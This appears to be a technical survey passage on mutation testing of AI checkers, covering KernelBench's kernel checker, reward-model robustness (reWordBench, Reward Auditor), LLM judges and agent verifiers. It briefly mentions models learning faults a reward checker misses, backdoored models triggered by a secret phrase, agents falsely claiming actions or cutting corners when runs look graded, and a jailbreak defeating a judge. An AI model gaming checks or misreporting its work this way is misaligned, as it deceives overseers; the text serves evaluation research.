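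Testers can find some equivalent mutants by compiling the original and the mutant and comparing the results. Identical compiled code means identical behaviour, so this method never wrongly labels a mutant as equivalent, but it misses many equivalent mutants whose compiled code differs. Shu and colleagues compared such methods with language models on 4,390 pairs of programs in Java and C. They used the F1 score, which is higher when a method finds more of the equivalent mutants and lower when it wrongly labels others as equivalent. Language models trained further on the task scored highest, above those that were only prompted. But a language model can wrongly label a real fault as equivalent, which removes it from the mutation score, so a tester should still check the model's labels.

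Neural networks can have equivalent mutants too. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. DeepMutation has an operator that swaps neurons' influence on later layers. A version that also moved all their connections would produce only equivalent mutants.

Sometimes a fault has an effect inside a system but safeguards stop it from doing harm. For self-driving cars, Shin calls a mutant weakly killed if the steering or throttle changes but safety does not, and strongly killed if the car breaks a safety rule that the original obeyed. If the control signals don't change in any test scenario, Shin would treat the mutant as approximately equivalent. This is risky because a weak set of scenarios would also show no change.

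### How Measuring the Checker counted its mutants

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, dealt with these problems by counting a mutant only after finding an input that exposed it. They tested the automatic checker of KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The checker runs a submitted kernel and a trusted reference on five random inputs and compares their outputs. Developers also use such checks as a reward in training, so a model can learn to write kernels with faults the checker misses.

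The researchers had a language model write kernels to mutate and kept only those that matched the benchmark's reference. They then applied 124 mutation rules, such as changing a plus to a minus, skipping the last step of a loop, or removing an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for one another.

| Stage | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Generated from 188 problems | 10,303 |
| Removed because they did not compile | 1,594 |
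| Removed as duplicates of other mutants | 279 |
| Removed as equivalent to the original | 177 |
| Distinct mutants left | 8,253 |
| Set aside because no valid input killed them | 869 |
| Mutants with a kill witness | 7,384 |

A kill witness is a valid input on which a mutant has been shown to fail. It proves that the mutant is not equivalent to the original and that a better choice of inputs could have caught it. KernelBench's official inputs killed 6,136 of the 7,384 mutants with a kill witness and missed the other 1,248, or 16.9%.

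Some of the 869 mutants without a witness are probably equivalent. Others may be real faults that comparing outputs can't reveal, such as a kernel that writes outside its assigned memory but happens to hit an unused area. If all 869 were real faults, the miss rate would be 25.7%, so the two figures give a range.

The lower figure depends on how hard the researchers looked for witnesses. Inputs written by a language model killed 431 mutants that had survived everything tried before. Without those inputs, the 431 mutants would not have been counted and the miss rate would have been about 12%. A tester who doesn't look hard for witnesses will therefore make the tool under test look better than it is.

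Compiling a kernel the usual way took about 200 seconds, so compiling 10,303 mutants would have taken 24 days. A faster method made the search practical by cutting the time to 84 milliseconds per mutant, or about a quarter of an hour in all.

#### Inputs that correct code fails

An input can kill a mutant merely because of rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two correct kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore disagree.

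KernelBench allows for this with a tolerance. If y is the reference's output and ŷ is the kernel's, the checker accepts the kernel when, for every number in the output,

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |y|.

The tolerance is usually generous, but it can be too small when large positive and negative numbers cancel out. Rounding errors grow with the inputs, while the final sum, and therefore the tolerance, may stay small. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel failed on a sum of 4,096 terms when mixed-sign inputs were scaled up by 300.

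A validity gate discards any input on which the correct, unaltered kernel fails, so that kernel serves as the control. The gate also exposed two larger problems that nobody could score fairly, because the benchmark's own reference, run at ordinary precision, fell outside the tolerance when compared with the same reference at higher precision.

#### Why an all-zeros softmax passes

The tolerance can also be far too loose. Softmax is a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

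softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) ÷ (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

One KernelBench problem applies it to 393,216 numbers. Because the outputs sum to 1, their average is 1 ÷ 393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A kernel that ignores its input and returns only zeros is therefore wrong by about that much on each output. The checker allows an error of at least 10⁻², about 4,000 times as much, so it accepts the kernel.

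The official inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so no single output stands out, and drawing more random numbers from the same range wouldn't help. An input with one number much larger than the rest would expose the fault, because softmax should return a value close to 1 in that position and a zero there would be obviously wrong. On a list of only 64 numbers, even inputs from the official range would expose it, since the average correct output would be about 0.016.

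The input range hides other faults too. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so deleting one that acts directly on the inputs has no effect when every input is positive.

#### Where the misses were

| Type of fault | Witnessed mutants | Missed by the official inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as plus changed to minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing, such as rows and columns swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
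| Semantic, such as the wrong choice in a tie | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as the last item skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation, such as threads not waiting | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as results stored with fewer digits | 271 | 78.6% |

(The rows add up to 7,362, slightly fewer than the 7,384 in the overall count.)

The overall miss rate of 16.9% depends heavily on the mix of mutants. Almost half of them are arithmetic faults, because kernels contain many plus and multiplication signs. If each type counted equally, the miss rate would be about 28%. The checker's chance of missing the next real fault depends on the kinds of mistakes models actually make, so neither figure measures it.

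One rule, which stores the result in a half-precision format, also raises the precision figure considerably. The official inputs missed 169 of its 183 mutants (92%), compared with about half of the other precision mutants. Half precision usually introduces an error of less than 0.1%, well within the benchmark's tolerance. These mutants count as faults only because Du and colleagues found other valid inputs on which they fail.

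#### What the score made possible

Du and colleagues recorded which inputs killed which mutants, so they could evaluate attempts to fix the checker. One such attempt, KernelBench-Verified, multiplies the official inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1 and reduces the tolerance to 10⁻³. These changes raised the detection rate by 8.5 percentage points on a pool of 8,215 mutants that also included some from whole neural networks. The new inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance contributed 4.5. KernelBench-Verified's developers had not been able to separate the two effects.

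The kill record also shows faults that the fix misses. The fix changes the size of the numbers but not the shape of the input, so it can't reach faults that appear only when, for example, the length of a list is not a multiple of the block size. It also misses the all-zeros softmax, because the new tolerance is still about 400 times the average output and none of the four multipliers brings any single output close to that tolerance.

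A second fix used a fuzzer, which generates random inputs over a very wide range. It detected 86.2% of the mutants, slightly more than the official inputs. But it also rejected correct kernels 107 times, because some of its inputs were so large that rounding errors exceeded the tolerance. Without control cases, the fuzzer would have looked like an improvement with no drawback. Du and colleagues rebuilt the fuzzer from a published description because its code was not available, so the original may behave somewhat differently. An early version of their test of KernelBench-Verified had already differed from the real one by using much larger inputs, and it wrongly suggested that KernelBench-Verified rejected correct kernels.

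The record also helped them choose better inputs. For each problem, software picked the input that killed the most mutants, then the one that killed the most of those remaining. Two inputs per problem killed 98.0% of the witnessed mutants, against 83.1% for the five official inputs. Because the software had chosen the inputs to kill those same mutants, the researchers had it choose again using only half of the mutants. The new pairs killed 94.8% of the other half. This is good evidence that the choice was not fitted to individual mutants. But both halves came from the same rules and kernels, so the result doesn't show how well the inputs would detect a kind of fault that none of the rules produces.

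In another experiment, a language model tried to write inputs that would kill 1,154 mutants that the official inputs had missed. It killed 42.9% when told only that tests may miss subtle bugs, 61.0% when given a list of fault types and a safe limit on input size, and 57.3% when given the code of some actual mutants. The list may not be better than the code, because the model made more attempts with the list. Even so, a tester who knows which types of fault a tool misses can apparently provide most of the benefit by sharing those types without revealing the mutants themselves.

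### Checks with no numerical reference

Most of this procedure would work for a reward model or an LLM judge. A tester can remove broken and duplicate mutants, require a witness for the rest, discard cases on which sound material fails, report each type of fault separately, and hold back some mutants for a final test. But the fast, automatic verdict does not carry over. Du and colleagues could check a mutant's output against a trusted reference in milliseconds, and nobody has such a reference for the quality of medical advice.

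The witness then has to come from somewhere else, and its form depends on the mutant. For altered code, it can be an input that makes the code return the wrong result. For a wrong dose, it can be the relevant line of a prescribing guide. For a planted model, it can be a set of transcripts in which the model misbehaves after the secret phrase and behaves normally without it. Witnesses are practical to obtain because a tester needs them only for the mutants. The panel of doctors can't assess every answer a reward model scores, but it could assess a hundred altered ones.

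The evidence that a mutant counts must come from outside the tool under test. If a tester keeps only the altered answers that a reward model scores lower than the originals, that model will catch 100% of them by construction. Using a second reward model trained on similar human ratings to choose the answers is a milder version of the same mistake, because faults that both models miss won't be counted.

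Kadir (2026), in *EduPluginBench*, shows how to validate mutants when the requirements are rules instead of numbers. The mutants were faulty versions of plug-ins for educational software, with faults such as collecting data without consent or exceeding a user's permissions. For each type of fault f, a check H_f returns 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it is not. A mutant p′ of a clean plug-in p counts only if

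H_f(p) = 0, H_f(p′) = 1, and H_g(p′) = H_g(p) for every other type g.

So the original must lack the fault, the mutant must have it, and nothing else on the list may have changed. The last condition is easy to overlook with text. If the answer with the wrong dose is also three sentences longer, a reward model might mark it down for length, and the tester would wrongly record that the model had detected the dosing error.

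Kadir tested 1,440 such mutants alongside 120 clean plug-ins. Adding checks based on the rules to ordinary software tests and security scans raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points. The full set of checks rejected none of the clean plug-ins, although with a sample of 120 the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The checks that validated the mutants and those that tried to detect them came from the same written rules, so Kadir treats the result as evidence that the checks apply those rules consistently, not that they would find defects in plug-ins from elsewhere.

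The validity gate is harder to reproduce. Du and colleagues could run a correct kernel on every input, but no reward model is known to be correct. The nearest substitute is agreement among human reviewers, who could compare each original answer with its mutant without knowing which is which. The tester would keep the pair only if the reviewers clearly preferred the original. This won't catch an error that all the reviewers share, but it will remove originals that were already bad and mutants that are no worse.

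Reviewers also have to assess how serious a fault is. Changing a dose from 500 to 501 milligrams changes the text but leaves the advice practically the same, so the mutant is equivalent for a judge of medical safety. Changing it to 50,000 milligrams may be so absurd that almost any judge would object. A tester can adapt DeepCrime's search to try doses in between, checking at each step whether the reviewers consider the error harmful and whether the judge detects it.

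Some mutants will remain unresolved, and the results should show how much they could change the score. Suppose the reviewers confirm that 70 of 100 altered answers are worse than the originals, find that 10 are no worse, and can't agree on the other 20. If the judge misses 14 of the 70 and 12 of the 20, its miss rate is 20% on the confirmed mutants and 29% if all the disputed ones are counted as real faults.

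## Scoring a tool whose answers vary from run to run

These miss rates apply only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. LLM judges often don't, because they choose their words partly at random. When two judges assessed the same material repeatedly in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini's 13.9%. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero cut these rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. The remaining flips probably came from rounding on the provider's computers, which can vary with how requests are grouped. Both models are small and old, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), whose judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that a judge's verdicts vary at temperature zero.

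### Why a different output is not a kill

The parcel program always returns the same result for the same parcel, so a different result from a mutant must come from the planted fault. If a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, a difference may be due to chance. A judge that flagged 14% of answers at random would give different verdicts on an original and its mutant about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). If every difference counted as a kill, that would be its mutation score.

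Planted models raise the same problem. Two copies of a network will disagree on some inputs if they are trained on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the data and other random choices.

### The statistical criterion

The usual remedy is DeepCrime's, which compares the accuracy of n trained copies of the original with that of n copies of the mutant. The test set kills the mutant if

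p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.5.

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread between runs. *Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of training records from faulty and correct networks, uses these thresholds with n = 15. If the originals average 98.0%, the mutants average 97.7%, and the spread is 0.3 points, then d = 1 and p is about 0.01, so the mutant counts as dead.

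The second condition, the effect-size threshold, should stop a trivial difference from counting just because the tester made many runs. At n = 15 it has no effect, because a difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations before p falls below 0.05, so any mutant that passes the first condition also passes the second. The threshold starts to matter only above about 30 runs of each version.

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) checked whether this criterion gives the same result when repeated. They trained 200 unaltered copies of a digit-recognition model and 200 copies for each of five amounts of deleted training data. Then they repeatedly drew 20 copies from each of two groups and applied DeepCrime's test.

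| Training data deleted | Draws that produced a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

Two testers who each trained their own copies with 9.29% of the data deleted would reach opposite conclusions about half the time. Tambon and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how likely a kill is instead of declaring one. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) calculates a "killing probability" for each input, which is the share of retrained copies on which that input exposes the fault. The same idea suits an LLM judge. If the judge flags a wrong dose in 7 of 10 runs and the correct dose in 1 of 10, reporting both figures is more informative than reporting that the mutant was killed.

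Scores still vary when testers make mutants by editing finished weights, because the edits involve random choices and their effect depends on which trained copy they edit. *MuFF* (2025) therefore also uses several copies of each mutant to get a stable score.

Oddly, adding tests can also undo a kill under this criterion. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, found cases in which 800 test images killed a mutant but 900 did not. The original and the mutant handled the extra images equally well, which diluted the difference in their average accuracy.

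The proposal tests each input separately. If 17 of 20 originals and 11 of 20 mutants get an image right, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.082, so the image doesn't kill the mutant. With 18 originals right, p is 0.031 and it does. One such image is enough, and adding more images can't reverse the result. But this rule makes false kills likely on a large test set. If copies of the network disagree about 200 images, and each image has a 2% chance of a false kill, an unaltered copy would produce about four false kills. The proposal lets testers require more than one killing input, and they would need to set that number by first trying the rule on unaltered copies.

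### Pairing the runs

Pairing each faulty run with a clean one makes better use of a small number of runs. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) planted 4,096 faults in seven small language models. One kind of fault wiped out the mask that marks which words a model should ignore. The researchers gave each model extra training with and without the fault, using the same five seeds, so each faulty run had a matching clean run that used the same data in the same order.

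The figures below are invented to show how the test works.

| Seed | Clean accuracy | Faulty accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 89.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 0.9 |

The two groups overlap, and the best faulty run beats two of the clean ones. But within every pair the faulty run is worse.

The sign-flip permutation test measures how surprising that is. If the fault had no effect, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs for the five differences would be equally likely. The total here is 2.8, and only the combination with five plus signs reaches it, so p = 1/32, or about 0.031. The test is one-sided because it counts only changes for the worse.

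With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32. If the second pair had gone the other way, the total would have been 2.2, two of the 32 combinations would have reached it, and p would have been 0.0625. So a kill at the 0.05 threshold requires all five differences to have the same sign. Their size doesn't matter, and since Jahan and colleagues set no minimum effect size, a fault that lowered the score by 0.01 points in every pair would count as killed. A tester who wanted p below 0.01 would need seven pairs.

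The test killed 1,598 of 1,955 mutants (82%) of models that classify text and 1,180 of 2,141 (55%) of models that generate it. Some of these kills may be due to chance. If none of the 4,096 mutations had any effect, a test with a 1-in-32 error rate would count about 128 mutants as killed. Jahan and colleagues describe measuring the error rate by running the test on pairs of clean runs, but they do not report the result. Even with five seeds, the project took 54,850 training runs and about 27,000 hours of GPU time, which explains why they didn't use more seeds.

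They discarded the survivors because they couldn't tell what those faults had done. *Deep4ge* also drops its survivors, on the grounds that they are probably equivalent. That is doubtful, because a fault that deleted 9.29% of the training data survived more than half of Tambon and colleagues' draws. Leaving out weak faults also makes a benchmark easier for any tool later tested on it.

### When the tool answers in prose

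A judge that writes a list of problems gives the tester no number to compare, and a verdict of "faulty" may be right for the wrong reason. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which plants faults in packets of evidence for research claims, counts the faults found and the correct verdicts separately. The choice of count affected which version of its judge looked better. With a calculator, the judge found 318 of 484 planted faults, against 307 without one, but reached the correct verdict on fewer packets (383 against 415).

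To score the fault, the tester must decide whether anything on the judge's list describes it. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) automated this decision. Its judges compared a written description of a software system with a diagram of the things in it, such as books and borrowers in a library, and listed what was wrong with the diagram. Eleven mutation operators planted one fault at a time. Five followed fixed rules, such as removing a class (a type of thing) or reversing a relationship. The other six used a language model to add something plausible but wrong. The operators produced 547 mutants from 50 diagrams.

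Every operator also wrote a short description of its fault, such as "the class Library is missing". Software turned that description, m, and each issue i on the judge's list into vectors, which point in similar directions when sentences have similar meanings. The judge killed the mutant if

the largest value of cos(m, i) over all issues i ≥ 0.55.

Delcourt and colleagues chose 0.55 because it best matched their own labels on 209 judgments. At that threshold, 86% of the recorded kills were real, and the rule detected 95% of the real ones. If these rates held across all the results, the overall kill ratio of 82.4% would correspond to a true ratio of about 75% (82.4 × 0.86 ÷ 0.95). They may not hold, because all 209 judgments came from one model and the team used the same judgments to choose the threshold and measure its accuracy.

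The researchers tested six judge configurations, combining three language models with two prompts, and compared the results with human assessment. Four annotators read the 428 issues that the judges had raised about ten unaltered diagrams, with two annotators on each issue. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of the issues. Krippendorff's α was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Another annotator settled the disputes.

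| Model | Mutants killed | Reported issues that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |

Across the six configurations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.624 and put 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of six items would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time, and with six points the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.95. The more detailed prompt did better on both measures, and the three models ranked in the same order on both. Each configuration judged each mutant only once, so we can't tell from this study how much the ranking would change on a second run.

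The kill ratio also doesn't measure how many of a tool's complaints are wrong. In the table, GPT-5 mini killed almost as many mutants as GPT-5.3 Codex, but nearly two-thirds of its complaints about unaltered diagrams were wrong. A longer list of complaints is more likely to match the planted fault by accident. If each irrelevant complaint had a 5% chance of matching, a list of 20 would score a false kill 64% of the time. A tester can measure these accidental matches by comparing the same fault description with the judge's list for the unaltered diagram. If "the class Library is missing" matches a complaint on that list, the match is a false alarm.

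### Matched controls

An unaltered original is the simplest control, but it lacks both the mutant's fault and any edit. A matched control adds a harmless edit of the same form. If the mutant changes "500 mg" to "5,000 mg", the matched control could change it to "0.5 g". A judge that flags both versions is probably reacting to the edit rather than the danger.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) used paired controls to test Sauron, a verifier that checks whether an AI agent met each requirement of a task. Sauron looks up the evidence for a claim in the record of the agent's actions or in the files the agent left behind. The test had 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault.

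| Fault | Faulty version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The reply claims an action that the agent never took | The reply claims an action that the agent did take |
| False denial | The reply denies sending anything, but the record shows a message sent | The same denial, and no message sent |
| Wrong order | An action moved to after the final reply | The original order |
| Gaming the test | An added statement that the agent cut corners because the run looked graded | No added statement |

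Only the first two kinds have controls with the same form of edit. Most of the 13 use the unaltered record, so a verifier could pass the last test in the table by flagging any odd insertion.

The score for each kind of fault is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the overall score is the average over the 13 kinds.

| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
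| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric, given the full record | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, given the full record | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |

Agent-as-a-Judge ranks ahead of Gandalf on detection alone, but subtracting false alarms reverses the order. After the subtraction, a verifier that always returns the same verdict earns no credit, except on one kind of fault where "requirement met" is the right answer for both members of the pair. A verifier that always answered "met" would score 1/13, or about 0.08, the same as Archipelago. Sauron's lead may be smaller in other tests because Sanayei and colleagues designed both Sauron and the faults, and all the records came from a single agent.

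*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) gives the clearest example of the danger of omitting controls. One judge flagged 87.1% of the mutants and a set of strict automatic tests caught 47.7%, so the judge would look far better if only mutants were scored. But the judge also flagged 53.3% of the correct cases, while the strict tests flagged none.

### How often an alarm is right

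When flaws are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if the false-alarm rate is moderate. Suppose a detector of hidden flaws flags 45 of 60 mutants and 12 of 60 controls. Its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. In this test, 45 of its 57 alarms (79%) were correct.

Now a laboratory uses it on 1,000 models, of which 5% are flawed. The detector flags about 37.5 of the 50 flawed models and 190 of the 950 sound ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

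37.5 ÷ (37.5 + 190) ≈ 16%.

Only one in twenty cases is faulty in actual use, compared with half in the test. The detector itself hasn't become worse. A clean result still helps a little, lowering the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 1.6%.

The 16% is uncertain. With 12 false alarms in 60, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 11% to 32%, and that alone puts the chance that an alarm is right between about 11% and 26%. The 5% is usually a guess, so a tester should repeat the calculation with several values for it.

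### What a perfect score allows

Suppose, again for illustration, that a tool catches 20 of 20 mutants. Its miss rate could still be well above zero. If it misses a share q of such faults, the chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

So the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 mutants without a miss, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. Anthropic's transcript scan found all four known incidents, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. None of the methods in *From Prose to Properties* raised a false alarm on the paper's 19 valid controls, so each could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

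These limits apply only if the mutants are independent, and mutants from one operator usually aren't. A judge will catch all 20 wrong doses or none of them, depending on whether it checks the numbers. In Sanayei and colleagues' test, Autorubric did well overall with the full record, but scored −0.94 where the agent's claims contradicted the stored files, because it nearly always flagged the control and passed the fault. Delcourt and colleagues' judges caught 97.8% of attributes borrowed from an unrelated subject, but 62.3% of missing attributes.

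A standard correction replaces the number of mutants, n, with a smaller effective number:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of mutants per operator and ρ is the correlation between results for mutants from the same operator. If the 20 mutants came from four operators, five from each, and ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 6.7 independent ones. The limit on the miss rate would rise from 14% to 36%. Mutants made from the same source case can be correlated in the same way. Running the tool ten times on each of the 20 mutants gives 200 verdicts and a better estimate for each mutant, but there are still only 20 mutants.

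### What a validation report must state

A reader can judge a mutation score only if the report gives:

- **Exclusions.** How many mutants the testers made, how many they removed and why, and what the score would be with the doubtful ones put back. Delcourt and colleagues re-examined 79 difficult mutants, found that 10 did little harm to the diagram, and kept them, which may make a good judge look slightly worse.
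- **The score for each operator.** Serious faults may need their own figure, as in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which counts misses separately for errors with the highest potential for harm.
- **The false-alarm rate.** The number of controls belongs beside it, along with whether they were unaltered or matched.
- **An interval for every rate.** The calculation should treat mutants from the same operator or source case as a group.
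- **The number of runs, and how the testers combined them.** In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, a single run of one judge caught 91.7% of the mutants with 20.0% false alarms. A majority vote over five runs caught 93.2% with 11.7%. The report should also name the exact model, because in *Pinned and Still Unstable* 12 of 15 expected rankings survived every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 survived a change of judge.

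## Testing reward models and harm classifiers

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers, which is also the form its training data takes. Each training example has a prompt x, an answer y₁ that people preferred and an answer y₀ that they rejected. Training adjusts the model's score r to make the average of

log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

as large as possible, where σ is the formula from the first section that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. The model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. By early 2025 some reward models reached 95% on RewardBench, a widely used set of such pairs.

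A reward model's benchmark accuracy can come from something other than the quality of the answers. In RewardBench's maths problems, the right solution always puts its final answer in a typeset box, and the wrong solution always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A scorer that checked only for the box would be 100% accurate. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, and one leading model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Another model's accuracy rose from 94% to 95%, so not every model relied on the box, but the original benchmark scores did not show this difference.

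### Three relations for a scorer

The simplest relation says that a paraphrase y′ should get the same score as the original answer y:

|r(x, y′) − r(x, y)| ≤ ε.

Reward scores have no natural unit, so the tester has to set ε relative to the spread of the model's scores, for example at a tenth of their standard deviation on ordinary answers.

Applied to changes of format, this relation invites the objection that format is part of quality. Wu and colleagues give the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks, which keeps the meaning but looks worse, so a lower score would be fair. Their reply is to make the same change T to both answers and compare only the ranking:

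r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₀) ⇔ r(x, T(y₁)) > r(x, T(y₀)).

If the quotation marks harm both answers equally, the better one should still score higher. This reply works for most changes but fails when people preferred y₁ for its layout or when the prompt asked for a particular one. During training, a reward model also compares answers that differ in format, and a test that gives both answers the same format can't show whether the model would score a neatly formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one. Swapping the formats, as in the maths problems, does test this.

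The third relation is directional. If y* is the answer y with a factual error inserted, then

r(x, y*) ≤ r(x, y) − δ,

where δ is again the smallest change that counts as detection.

### What reWordBench found

reWordBench applies 28 changes to RewardBench's pairs. Some use fixed templates, such as extra spaces around punctuation or a random web link at the end. Others imitate natural noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, and text converted to speech and back. The rest target maths, Python code or safety. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the best models of December 2024. Seven were ordinary reward models, and three were language models that read both answers and pick one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one model of each kind.

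| Change | Skywork-Reward (8 billion parameters) | Skywork-Critic (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |
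| Each program followed by the other's code, which never runs | 93 → 15 | 99 → 49 |

A model that could not tell the programs apart would score about 50%, so an accuracy of 22% means that the comments usually decided the result. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% on that test. On safety pairs, where the right choice is a refusal, adding a well-known jailbreak prompt lowered one 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 91% to 8%.

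The paraphrase figures are less certain than the code figures. Adding comments or unreachable code can't change what a program does, but a language model wrote the paraphrases and could have changed the meaning. The researchers checked only a small number of the automatic rewrites. In one of their examples, converting text to speech and back turned "sharks" into "sharps".

The drop in accuracy can also understate how often a ranking changed, because a pair that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong. If accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, the ranking has changed in at least 14% of pairs and possibly as many as 34%. Rankings also change when accuracy rises. Adding a random Twitter handle after the text raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 80%, so this irrelevant string changed the ranking in at least 9% of pairs.

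#### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases equal scores. Their training data had human ratings instead of pairs, so the usual aim was to bring the score close to the rating s. They added a penalty for any gap between an answer and its paraphrase:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

With α = 10, the results were as follows (accuracy in per cent, averaged over all the changes).

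| Type of pair | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The drop roughly halved for both kinds of chat, partly because the new model started from a lower accuracy. On safety, its drop was also smaller, but it was less accurate both before and after the changes. Unexpectedly, most of the improvement was on changes that the training never included. The drop on paraphrases hardly moved for difficult chat (6.6 points to 6.4) and rose slightly for reasoning.

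To see whether this led to better answers, the researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They also trained a model on these chosen answers. A language model then compared the results from the two reward models, and those from the penalised one won up to 59% of the time. Among answers of nearly equal length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each rate came from 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% is compatible with no difference. The same language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the training paraphrases and judged the final answers, so a comparison by people would be stronger evidence.

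### Reward Auditor

A paraphrase can leave a reward model's ranking of two answers unchanged while greatly narrowing the gap between their scores. Suppose the answers score 2.0 and 0.5, which gives the better one an 82% chance of being preferred. If they score 1.4 and 1.1 after the paraphrase, that chance falls to 57%, but a test that checks only the ranking still passes.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this loss of confidence. For each pair they compute

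D = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)) − σ(r(x′, y₁′) − r(x′, y₀′)),

where the primes mark the altered texts. They then apply the sign-flip permutation test that Jahan and colleagues used on planted faults. With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations of signs to try them all. The software therefore tries B random ones and counts the number c whose test statistic is at least as large as the real one:

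p = (c + 1) ÷ (B + 1).

If none of 999 random combinations gives a result as large as the observed one, p is 0.001. A reward model fails if p is below the chosen threshold and the effect size (the average of D divided by the standard deviation of D) is above a margin that the tester sets in advance.

The audit tested 26 reward models with ten changes to their inputs. Five altered the prompt, for example with typing errors or a stray username, and five altered the answers, for example with synonyms, a more elaborate layout or a translation. That makes 260 tests on the chat data alone. If none of the changes had any effect, about 13 tests would still fail by chance at a significance threshold of 0.05.

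The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure deals with this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. For L tests it finds the largest k such that at least k of the p-values are no greater than αk ÷ L, and it reports those. Zang and colleagues loosen the limit for the kinds of change that seem more likely to have real effects:

p ≤ αk ÷ (L × w),

where w is the estimated probability that the change has no effect. With α = 0.05, L = 10 and k = 4, the ordinary limit is 0.02. If w is 0.5 for changes to the answers, their limit rises to 0.04.

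Zang and colleagues conclude that 21 of the 26 models fail on chat, though their results table has at least one significant loss for 22. Translating the answers significantly reduced confidence in 22 models and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20, but adding spaces around punctuation did so in only three. The models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety.

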